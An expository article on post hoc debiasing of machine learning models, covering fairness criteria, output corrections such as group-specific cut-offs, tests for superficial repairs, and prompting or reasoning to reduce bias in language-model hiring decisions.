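# Post hoc debiasing of machine learning models: superficial repairs and the limits of API access

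## Bias, post hoc repair and levels of access

Post hoc debiasing means reducing bias in a machine learning model after its main training is over. This can involve rewording the model's instructions, correcting its decisions, altering its internal calculations or giving it a further, shorter round of training. The approach suits organisations that use models they did not build and could not afford to rebuild. Critics object that many such repairs are superficial because they improve a bias measurement but leave the cause in place, so the bias can return.

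Suppose an employer screens job applications with a large language model, a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment (a token). The employer is only the deployer of this model. The provider, the company that trained it, runs it on its own machines. The employer sends each application through an application programming interface (API) and receives a "yes" or "no" on whether to interview the applicant. The model is closed-weight, meaning that the provider does not release its parameters. After some months, the employer finds that one group of applicants gets interviews at a higher rate than another.

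Gaps of this kind appear in models from several providers. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) found racial and gender differences in interview rates of up to 12 percentage points once the prompt included realistic details about the company and the job. It used a matched-pair test, which compares a model's decisions on inputs that differ only in a cue to group membership, such as a name. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) applied the same kind of test to fourteen models, with a bare yes-or-no prompt and 24,024 pairs for each. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, called back applicants with distinctively White names 2.12 percentage points more often than applicants with distinctively Black names. Most of the models released since 2024 favored applicants with distinctively Black names, by up to 3.01 points, and the rest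 showed no significant gap. The employer therefore cannot infer from the history of human discrimination which group a model will disadvantage. It may also face legal claims over the gap. Gao and colleagues note that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that the software company Workday must face class-action claims that its screening algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers.

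The size and direction of a gap also depend on which output the employer looks at. Most of the recent models in that audit called back women more often than men. But *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite direction for salary estimates, which it collected from five models for 2,484 résumés, each in male and female versions. Every model gave the male versions a higher average salary, by 0.98% to 2.82%. Part of that gap came from stereotyped descriptions in the résumés ("decisive" for men, "empathetic" for women) rather than from names and pronouns.

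### Two senses of bias

The bias the employer has noticed is unequal treatment of social groups. The decision varies with a protected attribute, a characteristic such as race or sex that should not affect it. Machine learning researchers also use "bias" for a model's reliance on misleading features of its data. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes these as non-essential features, such as the background of a photograph, whose link to the correct label tends to change when the data change.

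The standard example of a model's opportunity to learn a shortcut comes from chest X-rays. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained image classifiers on scans from two hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of scans from one and 1.2% from the other. Ranking the pooled scans by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861 (the AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with pneumonia ranks above a randomly chosen patient without it). The networks could identify the hospital from the image more than 99.9% of the time, and could therefore use it to predict pneumonia. A model trained on both systems reached an AUC of 0.931 on new scans from the same systems but only 0.815 on scans from Indiana.

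Bias in hiring models need not involve applicants' race or sex. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) found that language models favor résumé summaries they generated themselves. In the paper's simulations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own summaries.

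The two problems merge when the misleading feature is a protected attribute or a stand-in for one. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, showed that disease classifiers pick up age, sex and race from medical images, and that models that encode more of this information tend to have larger gaps in error rates between groups. Deleting the attribute, the most obvious repair, does not work when stand-ins remain, such as the college listed on a résumé without a name. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call this repair "fairness through unawareness" and reject it because a model can predict the deleted attribute from other features.

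### Repair before, during and after training

*Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (Xian, Wan and Zhao, 2025) sorts the classical remedies by stage. Pre-processing cleans or reweights the training data. In-processing adds a fairness constraint to the training objective. Post-processing changes the trained model's scores or decisions without changing the model itself. The employer controls neither the provider's data nor its training run, so it cannot apply the first two to the main model.

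Post hoc debiasing includes post-processing, new instructions, internal edits and later fine-tuning (further training on examples of a particular task). Terminology varies. *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues, 2023) uses "pre-processing" for any change to the model's inputs, so an anti-bias instruction counts as pre-processing even though it is added after training.

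### Two fairness criteria

The employer needs a way to measure whether a repair has worked. Suppose it takes 200 past applications, 100 from each group, and has experienced recruiters judge which applicants were qualified.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 60 | 40 |
| Qualified and interviewed | 48 | 28 |
| Unqualified applicants | 40 | 60 |
| Unqualified and interviewed | 12 | 12 |
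| Interview rate | 60% | 40% |
| True positive rate (share of the qualified interviewed) | 80% | 70% |
| False positive rate (share of the unqualified interviewed) | 30% | 20% |

Write G for the applicant's group, Q for being qualified (1 or 0) and D for the decision (1 for an interview). Statistical parity requires that each group receive each decision at the same rate:

P(D = 1 | G = A) = P(D = 1 | G = B)

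The table gives 60% against 40%, a violation of 20 percentage points. Equalized odds, the criterion that Hardt and colleagues proposed, requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates:

P(D = 1 | G = A, Q = q) = P(D = 1 | G = B, Q = q), for q = 1 and for q = 0

Here the rates are 80% against 70% and 30% against 20%, a violation of 10 percentage points in each pair. A weaker variant, equal opportunity, requires only equal true positive rates.

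The two numbers differ because the groups contain different numbers of qualified applicants. If the model had interviewed qualified and unqualified applicants in group B at the same rates as in group A, it would have interviewed 32 of the 40 qualified and 18 of the 60 unqualified, or 50% of the group. Ten points of the parity gap therefore come from the model treating the groups differently, and the other ten come from the groups' different shares of qualified applicants. A flawless screener that interviewed every qualified applicant and nobody else would have the same 20-point parity gap as the model in the table, but it would satisfy equalized odds.

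Parity can also hide a bad repair. If the employer interviews 20 more unqualified applicants from group B, both rates reach 60% and the parity gap vanishes. But qualified members of group B are no better off, as 70% of them are still interviewed, compared with 80% in group A. The gap in false positive rates also grows from 10 points to 23. Hardt and colleagues make the general criticism that parity allows careful selection in one group and careless selection in the other, as long as the percentages match.

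Applying equalized odds in practice requires knowing who was qualified. An employer rarely learns how the people it rejected would have performed, and recruiters' judgments may be prejudiced. Matched pairs avoid this problem by holding qualifications fixed, so that any difference in interview rates comes from the cue. Neither criterion takes causes into account. Hardt and colleagues prove that no measure based only on group, outcome and decision can distinguish between certain situations that arise in different ways and may call for different judgments of fairness.

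### Where a repair can act, and what access it needs

A repair can act at five places, which the table below ranks from shallow to deep. The repairs a deployer can attempt depend on which of four levels of access it has to the model. With text only, it can send inputs and read answers. With log-probabilities, it also sees the logarithms of the probabilities the model gives to possible next tokens, so it can tell a narrow "yes" from a confident one. With a fine-tuning service, it supplies training examples and the provider lets it use an adjusted copy of the model, whose parameters stay hidden. With full weights, it can run, inspect and change the model itself.

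| Place of repair | What changes | Least access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The instructions that accompany each application | Text only |
| Output | The decision, after the model has given its answer or score | Text only for a yes or no; log-probabilities for a graded score |
| Decoding | The scores of candidate tokens, just before the model emits one | Log-probabilities for a one-word answer; control of generation for longer text |
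| Representations | The vectors of numbers by which the model encodes an input | Full weights, or an equivalent service from the provider |
| Weights | The parameters themselves, through further training or direct edits | Fine-tuning service for training; full weights for direct edits |

Karvonen and Marks tried to reduce bias by adding instructions to the prompt. They tested four, ranging from a short reminder of discrimination law to a detailed set of fairness principles. Other methods adjust the model's outputs. Hardt and colleagues apply different cut-offs to the scores of different groups, while Xian and colleagues train a small second classifier on a closed model's log-probabilities. If the provider withholds log-probabilities, a deployer can estimate the probabilities by asking the same question many times with some randomness switched on and counting the answers, but this costs more.

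*Beyond Hidden-Layer Manipulation* (2025) describes a decoding repair that shifts the final token scores without retraining. The researchers chose to adjust these scores after edits to deeper layers had severely degraded the generated text. Karvonen and Marks did edit deeper layers, finding the directions along which a model's representations of Black and White, or male and female, candidates differ and moving every input's representation to the midpoint. Their repair is related to concept erasure, which alters representations so that a chosen attribute can no longer be read from them.

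A deeper repair does not always require more access to the model. Fine-tuning, the deepest kind of repair, changes the weights, but a deployer can order it from a provider that gives no access to the model's internal representations. The deployer then cannot see what the repair did inside the model.

Auditors use a different set of terms for access and do not agree on what they mean. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, define black-box access as queries and answers, grey-box access as that plus some internal information such as token probabilities, and white-box access as full access to the model, including fine-tuning. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, also count log-probabilities as grey-box. But *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-,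 and Black-Box Access* (2026) gives a company that deploys someone else's model as its typical grey-box investigator, because the company holds the logs and the prompts. An auditor would therefore classify our employer's text-only access as black-box, while a forensic investigator would classify it as grey-box. Casper and colleagues add "outside-the-box" access, meaning documents, training data and the results of internal tests, which a provider could share without giving access to the model itself.

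### Three tests of a superficial repair

A repair may be superficial if the protected attribute can still be read from the model's representations. Researchers usually test for this with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict the attribute from the representations. In *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022) probed RoBERTa, a language model they had fine-tuned to predict occupations from short biographies. They measured bias as the correlation between a profession's share of women and the model's gender gap in true positive rates for that profession. Without any repair, the correlation was 0.76. Balancing the sexes within each profession in the fine-tuning data reduced it to 0.32, but the probe could extract gender about as well as before. When they trained only the final classification layer on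 balanced data, the correlation fell to 0.15, although the language model's internals had not changed.

Another sign is that the bias returns after further training. Orgad and colleagues froze the language model that they had fine-tuned on balanced data and retrained its classification layer on the original, unbalanced biographies. The correlation rose from 0.32 to 0.70. *Debiasing isn't enough!* (2022) reports a similar result, with bias scores rising in both debiased and untreated models over 5,500 steps of fine-tuning on ordinary tasks. By contrast, Jin and colleagues argued in 2021 that debiased models stay debiased after fine-tuning. Much depends on the new data, since any model can learn a bias from biased examples. It is therefore more informative to compare how much bias returns after different repairs when the models are trained further on the same data.

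The bias may also return without any further training when the wording or the cues change. Karvonen and Marks tested open models under anti-bias instructions and found racial gaps below 2 points in a simple hiring prompt. When they added a company's name, location and description of its culture, the gap in one of the models, Mistral Small 24B, rose from 2 to 11 points in favour of Black candidates. Three commercial models developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Asking those models to reason before answering removed the gap, but telling them to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought it back. Decisions also shifted when names were removed and race was signalled by an affiliation with Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black. Bias that returns in these tests is hard to dismiss, because the new prompts resemble real use more closely than the old one did, while passing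 them is weaker evidence because they cover only the variations that somebody thought to try.

These tests can disagree. In the occupation study, removing names and gendered words from the fine-tuning data gave the lowest probe reading of any repair, and retraining the last layer barely moved the correlation used to measure bias, from 0.70 to 0.71. By both internal tests this was the most thorough repair, although it had hardly reduced that correlation. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, studied models that rely on shortcuts such as shared words to judge how two sentences relate. The more strongly they debiased a model against a shortcut, the more easily a probe could find it in the model's representations. Yang and colleagues note that a model may encode a demographic attribute without using it in its predictions,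 although in their X-ray models the two usually went together.

The employer cannot weigh such results against each other for its own model. A probe requires access to the model's internal representations, which the provider does not share, and the retraining test requires at least a fine-tuning service. With access only to text, the employer can change the wording and the cues and count the interviews again.

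## The case for correcting the outputs

The vectors inside a model harm people only when they lead to a decision, such as denying someone a job or a loan. On this view, a deployer that makes its decisions fair has done what fairness requires, whatever the model still encodes. Statistical parity and equalized odds are themselves properties of decisions, so correcting the decisions directly changes what the deployer wants to change. A new prompt or further training changes it indirectly, by an amount that is hard to predict. The correction can also be very small. The simplest version below consists of four probabilities, which a company could print in a policy document, show to an auditor and revise a month later.

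Correcting the outputs leaves the cause of the bias in the model. Defenders can reply that it cannot affect applicants as long as every decision passes through the correction, and the deployer controls whether that happens. Hardt and colleagues also argue that a lender that cares only about profit has little reason to improve poor predictions for a small group, because the group's members bear the harm when loans are refused. Under equalized odds, those poor predictions reduce the lender's profit, so it gains from collecting better data about the group.

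### Correcting a yes-or-no model

Suppose a lender's model approves 80% of the creditworthy applicants in group A and 20% of the others. In group B, it approves 60% of the creditworthy applicants and 10% of the others. The lender has records of past applicants that give their group, the model's decision and whether they were creditworthy. The method of Hardt and colleagues needs only these records, so the lender doesn't have to go back to the applications.

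For a new applicant, the correction uses only the group and the model's answer, so four probabilities describe it completely: the chance of final approval after a "yes" and after a "no", in each group. If the lender turns some of group A's approvals into refusals at random, A's true positive and false positive rates shrink in proportion, reaching zero when it refuses everyone. If it turns some refusals into approvals at random, both rates rise toward 100%. On a graph of true positive rate against false positive rate, each group has its own four-sided figure containing the combinations the lender can reach, with corners at refusing everyone, following the model, reversing the model and approving everyone.

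Equalized odds requires both groups to sit at the same point, which must lie where the two figures overlap. Within the overlap, the lender picks the point with the lowest expected cost of wrong approvals and wrong refusals. Costs and constraints are both linear in the four probabilities, so this is a small linear program that a computer solves at once. Here the lender should keep a random 78.125% of A's approvals and approve a random 6.25% of B's refusals:

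- Group A, true positive rate: 0.78125 × 80% = 62.5%
- Group A, false positive rate: 0.78125 × 20% = 15.625%
- Group B, true positive rate: 60% + 0.0625 × 40% = 62.5%
- Group B, false positive rate: 10% + 0.0625 × 90% = 15.625%

If half of all applicants are creditworthy, this point gives the cheapest fair policy whenever a bad loan costs between 4/9 and 4 times as much as missing a good one. Outside that range, the cheapest fair policy is to approve everybody or nobody.

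The next table shows the expected results for 1,000 creditworthy applicants and 1,000 others in each group.

| | A before | A after | B before | B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creditworthy and approved | 800 | 625 | 600 | 625 |
| Not creditworthy and approved | 200 | 156 | 100 | 156 |
| Share of correct decisions | 80% | 73.4% | 75% | 73.4% |

The correction achieves equality mostly by making things worse for A. It denies loans to 175 creditworthy members of A who would otherwise have received them and gives loans to 25 creditworthy members of B, so the number of creditworthy people with a loan falls from 1,400 to 1,250. Decisions become less accurate even in B, because a random draw from the refused applicants adds 56 bad loans along with the 25 good ones. The draw also doesn't single out the people whom the model refused because of their group.

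Because the correction is random, two members of A with identical applications can get different decisions, and the lender can give the refused applicant no reason except chance. The correction also deliberately treats the groups differently. A member of B whom the model approves is certain to get a loan, while an approved member of A has a 78% chance. Even if names had no effect on the model's output and it approved both applicants in a matched pair, the final decisions would still fail the matched-pair test, with a gap of 22 percentage points in favor of B. A deployer therefore has to decide which kind of fairness it wants before correcting anything.

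### Using scores

With a graded score, the correction can be less wasteful, because the lender can set a separate cut-off for each group and refuse the weakest of A's approved applicants rather than a random selection. Equal opportunity, the weaker criterion, then needs only one fixed cut-off per group and no randomness. Equalized odds may still need randomness, in which case a group gets two cut-offs. Applicants above the upper one get a loan, those below the lower one do not, and the lender approves those in between at random with a set probability.

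Hardt and colleagues compared the profit a lender would make under these options, using 301,536 TransUnion credit scores from 2003 that covered four racial groups. They assumed the lender would make money on a group of borrowers if at least 82% of them did not default. The lender earned 99.3% of the maximum profit with a single cut-off for everyone, 92.8% with equal opportunity, 80.2% with equalized odds and 69.8% with statistical parity. Equalized odds reduced profit so much because the scores predicted default best for white applicants, but the lender had to classify everyone "as poorly as the hardest group".

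### Why good probabilities are enough

A model built without regard to fairness can be a good starting point for a fair one. Hardt and colleagues prove that correcting an ideal score works as well as the best fair classifier. An ideal score equals the true probability of repayment given everything in the application and the applicant's group. Any fair classifier, however complicated, can be replaced by a procedure that needs only this score and the applicant's group. For each new applicant, the procedure picks at random another person from the same group with the same score, and issues the decision that the classifier would give that person. The two are equally likely to repay, so the error rates in each group stay the same on average.

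Real scores only approximate the ideal one. Within each group and outcome, the share of people above a given cut-off may differ between the real score and the ideal one. If d is the largest such difference, then by the theorem the corrected classifier's expected loss exceeds the best possible by at most 2√2 × d, for losses between 0 and 1.

Xian and Zhao (2024), in *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification*, extend the result to cases where the deployer does not know the applicant's group. Their rule needs two sets of probabilities given the application x: one for the label Y (here, whether the applicant is creditworthy) and one for group membership. It chooses the decision y that minimizes

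P(Y ≠ y | x) + Σₖ P(group k | x) × w(y, k)

The first term is the chance of being wrong. The second raises or lowers the penalty for each decision according to the groups the applicant probably belongs to, using weights w from a linear program. For statistical parity between two groups, the applicant's cut-off is the average of the two groups' cut-offs, weighted by the probability that the applicant belongs to each. If the cut-off were 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, an applicant with a 70% chance of belonging to A would face a cut-off of 0.54. For equalized odds, the "groups" are combinations such as "creditworthy member of B", so the deployer has to estimate label and group jointly.

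The rule is optimal if both sets of probabilities are correct. Errors in the label probabilities reduce accuracy but leave fairness intact, while errors in the group probabilities can break fairness. Fairness still holds under a weaker condition called multicalibration, which requires that, among people who receive the same predictions, the actual share belonging to each group matches the predicted share. Xian and Zhao also show that, with imperfect group probabilities, the possible loss of accuracy grows as the permitted gap shrinks. This helps explain why accuracy often drops sharply when a deployer insists on near-perfect equality.

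Post-processing is one of several routes to the optimum. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints* (2024) derives methods that aim at the same best classifier by resampling the data or by changing how heavily errors are weighted during training. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) extends the adjustable cut-off to several protected attributes at once. In theory, then, a deployer that can only post-process can still reach the optimum, provided the model's probabilities are good.

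Alabdulmohsin and Lucic (2021), in *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Debiasing Trained Machine Learning Models*, prove a related result for statistical parity and explain why some randomness is unavoidable. A version of their example has 120 applicants. Group 1 contains 30 people who will certainly default and 40 identical people with an even chance of repaying. Group 2 contains 30 certain defaulters and 20 certain repayers. The best policy under parity approves all 20 repayers, which is 40% of group 2. To match that rate, it must approve 28 of the 70 people in group 1, all from the 40 who are identical. It has to choose them at random, because a fixed rule would approve either all 40 or none.

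Their algorithm replaces each group's sharp cut-off with a narrow band, across which the chance of approval climbs from 0 to 1. With a band of width γ and N cases to fit it, they show that with high probability

error ≤ best fair error + 2γ + 8(2 + 1/γ)/N^(1/3) + (average error of the scores) + (a sampling term)

As N grows and γ slowly shrinks, every term except the score error vanishes. But the guarantee is weak at ordinary sample sizes. With γ = 0.1 and a million cases, the third term alone is 0.96, so the bound allows almost any error rate.

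In experiments on Adult, a standard dataset for predicting whether a person in the US census earned over $50,000, the correction cut a random forest's parity gap between the sexes from 38 points to 1. Accuracy fell from 85.7% to 84.4%, compared with 81.0% for the method of Hardt and colleagues (adapted to parity) and 83.9% for a method that retrains the model under a fairness constraint. The loss of accuracy was larger for photographs, where one image classifier's gap fell from 43 points to 1 and its accuracy from 77.8% to 71.3%.

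### Correcting without asking for the group

Most post-processing methods apply a different rule to each group and so need to know every applicant's group at the moment of decision. Țifrea, Lahoti and colleagues (2023), in *FRAPPÉ*, avoid this by adding a learned correction T to the model's raw score:

f_fair(x) = f_base(x) + T(x)

T depends on all the applicant's features x and can be much simpler than the original model, often just a weighted sum. Training T balances a penalty for unfairness against a penalty for moving too far from the original scores. Only the unfairness penalty requires examples where the applicant's group is known.

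For generalized linear models, a family that includes linear and logistic regression, the researchers prove that this objective differs only by a constant from the objective for training a fair model from scratch with the same unfairness penalty, so the two procedures have the same solution. They have no such proof for neural networks, but in their experiments on Adult and a dataset of crime rates in US communities, the corrections matched the trade-offs of three in-processing methods.

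FRAPPÉ has a clear advantage when few people have disclosed their group. The researchers kept all of Adult's training data but revealed the sex of only 0.1% of the people in it. A model trained with the fairness penalty from the start struggled to beat a trivial baseline that randomly replaces some of the original model's decisions with favorable ones. The FRAPPÉ correction kept error and the fairness gap low because the base model had already learned to predict income from the full data.

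The corrected decisions still depend on race, however. On COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending among US defendants, T(x) correlated strongly with race, and also with useful predictors such as the number of earlier offenses. With FRAPPÉ, the deployer does not have to ask about race, but the method in effect infers it from the other features.

A company may also want to change as few decisions as possible, for instance because experts have already checked the model. Di Gennaro, Laugel and colleagues (2024), in *Post-processing fairness with minimal changes*, multiply the raw score by a learned factor and penalize factors that differ from 1. On COMPAS and a law school dataset, their method changed fewer predictions than competing methods with similar accuracy and fairness. A competing method with access to each person's race still achieved a better trade-off on both datasets.

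### The large comparison

Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, tested many researchers' assumption that a method as simple as post-processing must be inferior to changing the data or the training. They concluded that earlier comparisons contained two mistakes. Researchers had required exact equality from post-processing while allowing competing methods a small gap, and they had let those methods start from better underlying models.

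Cruz and Hardt introduced "unprocessing" to correct for the second mistake. They take a model that was trained to be fair, keep its scores, and choose the cut-off for each group that gives the highest accuracy, ignoring fairness. This shows how good the underlying scores are. They can then post-process those scores to any chosen gap and compare models at that gap.

The study compared four standard types of model, alone and in combination with five fairness methods that act before or during training, for a total of 20 approaches. The researchers trained 50 versions of each approach with different settings, or 1,000 models per dataset. They used five prediction tasks from US census surveys, with 0.6 to 2.3 million records each, and ran every task once with four racial groups and once with two. A medical survey of 49,075 records brought the total to 11 scenarios and 11,000 models. In each scenario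 they picked the model with the highest unprocessed accuracy, ignoring fairness, and post-processed it to a range of permitted gaps in equalized odds. At every gap it matched or beat all the other models, within 95% confidence intervals.

Fairness methods had some use in this study. On three of the five census tasks with four groups, the most accurate model used one. The method produced better scores, which post-processing could then turn into any desired balance of accuracy and fairness. Cruz and Hardt also weaken the objection about randomness. In one of their examples, allowing a gap of 5 points between groups made random decisions unnecessary.

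Hardt co-invented the winning method, though the code and results are public. A more serious limitation is that the study used only tabular data, with no text or images, and standard methods probably produce scores close to the true probabilities on tabular data. Results on the medical survey, the smallest dataset, were also much noisier, and Cruz and Hardt accept that scores from small datasets may be further from ideal.

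### When correction fails

Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, had already shown that correcting a finished model can fail badly. In a version of their example with concrete numbers, half of all applicants repay. Members of group 1 are more likely to repay, and predicting repayment from group alone is right 90% of the time. Predicting it from payment record alone is right 80% of the time, and among people with the same outcome, payment record is unrelated to group.

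A model optimized only for the accuracy of its yes-or-no answers will ignore the payment record and approve exactly the members of group 1. The correction then receives only the group and an answer that duplicates it, so it can satisfy equalized odds only by approving everyone with the same probability, which lowers accuracy to 50%. Approving exactly the people with a good payment record would have been fair and 80% accurate.

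The payment-record rule can be recovered exactly if the model reports probabilities, which keep information that yes-or-no answers discard. In group 1, the model would give about 97% to people with a good record and 69% to people with a bad one. In the other group, the figures would be 31% and 3%. A cut-off of 80% for group 1 and 20% for the other group would therefore separate good records from bad ones in both.

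Alabdulmohsin and Lucic dismiss the 2017 result because, they say, it concerns corrections with access only to binary predictions. But their reply does not cover Woodworth and colleagues' second example, in which the model may use only one feature. Training selects group membership as that feature, so even the model's graded scores contain no information about payment records, and no choice of cut-offs can restore it. Woodworth and colleagues recommend training with an approximate fairness constraint on half the data and then correcting the resulting model on the other half.

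The optimality theorems and the counterexamples are therefore compatible. Post-processing does well when the scores retain what the application reveals about the outcome, as they seem to in large tables of census data, and badly when the model has discarded that information, either by reducing it to a yes or no or because the model was too limited to use it. A deployer with enough past cases can check for this loss by testing whether the contents of the application help predict the outcome within a group even after taking the score into account. If they do, the correction is starting from incomplete information.

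### Comparisons since then

Later studies mostly support post-processing when the fairness requirement is strict. Xian and Zhao's test datasets included 393,423 online biographies, from which a language model had to predict one of 28 occupations. Across their datasets, methods that act during training were sometimes more accurate, but in most cases they could not reduce the gaps between groups as far as post-processing did. Xian and Zhao attribute this to the difficulty of optimizing for accuracy and fairness at once.

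*Where to Intervene?* (Angelozzi and Arcolezi, 2026) compared the stages at which bias can be corrected, using models trained on artificial records with noise added to protect the privacy of the people in the original data. Across four datasets, two post-processing methods, including that of Hardt and colleagues, tended to offer the best balance of fairness and accuracy. Constraints during training preserved accuracy but reduced the gaps between groups less.

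*Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025) reports a result that favors training-time correction. On Adult, equalized-odds post-processing left a gap of 2.12 points with 80.25% accuracy, while the paper's training penalty left a gap of 2.27 points with 83.31% accuracy. But the penalized model also ranked people better, with an AUC of 90.15% against 84.35%. Some of its lead may therefore come from better scores, a confound that unprocessing is meant to remove. An overview from June 2026, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, still says that training-time methods typically achieve the best trade-off.

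Combining the two approaches does not reliably help. In *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026), models trained with a fairness constraint and then corrected afterwards generally performed between the two methods used alone.

### What a deployer needs

The first requirement is a usable score. Our employer receives only "yes" or "no", which limits it to the wasteful four-probability correction unless it can obtain or estimate log-probabilities. Even a numerical score may be of little use if nearly all its values are close to 0 or 1. Alabdulmohsin and Lucic found that two simpler methods failed on image classifiers with such scores because the methods could not randomize among people with almost identical scores.

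The deployer also needs many past cases with known groups and trustworthy outcomes. The employer's 10-point gap in true positive rates rested on only 100 qualified applicants. Its standard error is about 9 points, so the gap could easily be due to chance, and a correction fitted to it could create a bias where none existed. A formal guarantee takes far more data. If the rarest combination of group and outcome makes up a tenth of the population, about 103,000 cases are enough to distinguish a perfectly fair model from one with a 10-point gap with 95% confidence, according to a conservative bound by Woodworth and colleagues.

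The population and the model must also stay much as they were when the deployer fitted the correction. Suppose the lender's provider updates the model, and the true positive rate in B rises from 60% to 70% while everything else stays the same. Creditworthy members of B would now be 10 points behind those of A without a correction, but the old correction puts them 9 points ahead. Xian and Zhao also warn that their corrected scores do not stay fair if the deployer moves the cut-off to accept more or fewer people, so a deployer that does this has to fit the correction again.

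Finally, the deployer must be legally allowed to use the protected attribute. Seven of the twelve post-processing methods that Di Gennaro and colleagues list require it for every new decision. Țifrea and colleagues consider this often untenable, since people would have to state their ethnicity before learning whether they qualify for credit, and they object on ethical and practical grounds to guessing it. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust the scores of employment-related tests, or to use different cut-offs, on the basis of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. An employer that treated its model's score as such a test could not lawfully set a separate cut-off for each racial group. Methods that work without the attribute avoid explicit group cut-offs, but a correction that tracks race as closely as FRAPPÉ's did on COMPAS may still face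 a legal challenge.

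## The case for instructing and training the model

Employers already tell recruiters to ignore race, and few people object, whereas a separate cut-off for each racial group may be unlawful. An employer can instruct a large language model to ignore race too, by adding a sentence or two to the text it sends with each application. The employer doesn't need to know the applicants' group membership or have access to the model's weights, and it can start without the thousands of past outcomes that a reliable output correction requires.

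The argument gets stronger as models become more capable. A model that can summarize employment law and point out a stereotype in someone else's writing already knows enough to apply the rule to its own decisions, even if it doesn't do so unprompted. An instruction may also help the right individuals, because a model that follows the rule can reconsider each person's qualifications, while the lender's four-probability correction picks people at random. A one-sentence instruction can cover race, age, religion and disability together, including combinations for which the employer has too few past cases to fit a correction. The instruction also applies to outputs that have no cut-off to move, such as a written summary of a candidate.

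The weakness of an instruction is that its effect is not guaranteed. Hardt and colleagues could calculate how their correction would change error rates before using it, but an employer who instructs a model has to measure how it responds.

### What each method changes

A model gives an answer with probability p(answer | text) after reading some text. An anti-bias prompt changes the text but not the model, so the decision now comes from p(answer | instruction, application). Reasoning before answering also adds text, but the model writes it. In self-correction, the model receives its first answer and a request to review it, and the decision comes from p(new answer | application, first answer, request). None of this added text carries over to the next application, so the employer has to send the instruction again each time for it to have an effect.

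Training changes the function p itself. The simplest kind raises the probability of good example answers. Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same question and teaches the model to favor the better one. In a common version, direct preference optimization, the developer keeps a frozen copy of the model for reference and calculates a margin for each pair:

m = β × [log(p(good) / p_ref(good)) − log(p(bad) / p_ref(bad))]

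Training then minimizes −log(1 / (1 + e^(−m))). With β = 0.1, a model that has doubled the probability of the good answer and halved that of the bad one has a margin m of about 0.14, which lowers the loss from 0.69 to 0.63. The loss flattens as m grows, so pairs that the model already separates well change it little. The developer needs examples of better and worse answers but not the group membership of real applicants. A provider can do this training for all its customers.

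### An early success with prompts

*Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin, Askell and colleagues, 2023) reported an influential early result in favor of prompting. The researchers wanted to measure discrimination in many possible uses of a model, including some that nobody had yet deployed. They had a language model write prompts for 70 types of decision, such as whether someone should get financing or housing. They then varied the person's age, gender and race in each prompt and recorded the probability that Claude 2.0, a current Anthropic model at the time, gave to a "yes".

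The discrimination score compares groups in log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of a "yes". Without any intervention, Claude 2.0 discriminated in favor of some groups and against others in certain settings. The most effective additions to the prompt stated that discrimination was illegal or told the model to ignore demographic information. They cut the average score to about 0.15, a difference that would raise a 50% chance of a "yes" to 53.7%. The new decisions had a correlation of about 92% with the original ones, so the model had not reduced discrimination by ignoring the rest of the case or approving everyone.

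The result concerns one model from 2023, and later hiring studies are less encouraging. When Karvonen and Marks made the hiring prompt more realistic, they still found large gaps despite anti-bias instructions. Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) found in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* that neither a fairness statement nor a request for reasons reliably reduced gender bias in older models.

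### Reasoning before the answer

Many newer models write out intermediate steps before answering. In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) tested whether this reduces implicit bias, the associations that appear in indirect tasks even when a model gives egalitarian answers to direct questions.

Their test resembles one that psychologists use on people. The model gets a shuffled list of words, such as "salary" and "wedding", and must write one of two names, such as Ben or Julia, after each word. The score is the share of career words paired with the man's name, plus the share of family words paired with the woman's name, minus 1. A perfect stereotype scores 1, an even split scores 0 and a perfect reversal scores −1. Apsel and Jones ran fifteen such tests, covering race, gender, religion and health, 50 times per model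 and setting.

| Models | Average score without reasoning | Average score with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (without) and o3 (with) | 0.413 | 0.130 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.589 | 0.181 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.519 | 0.491 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.462 | 0.461 |

Apsel and Jones report reductions of up to 91%. That figure matches the fall in the score of OpenAI's models, from 0.998 to 0.094, on the test for associations of Black and White people with guilt and innocence. Claude's score on the careers and family test fell further, from 0.995 to 0.028.

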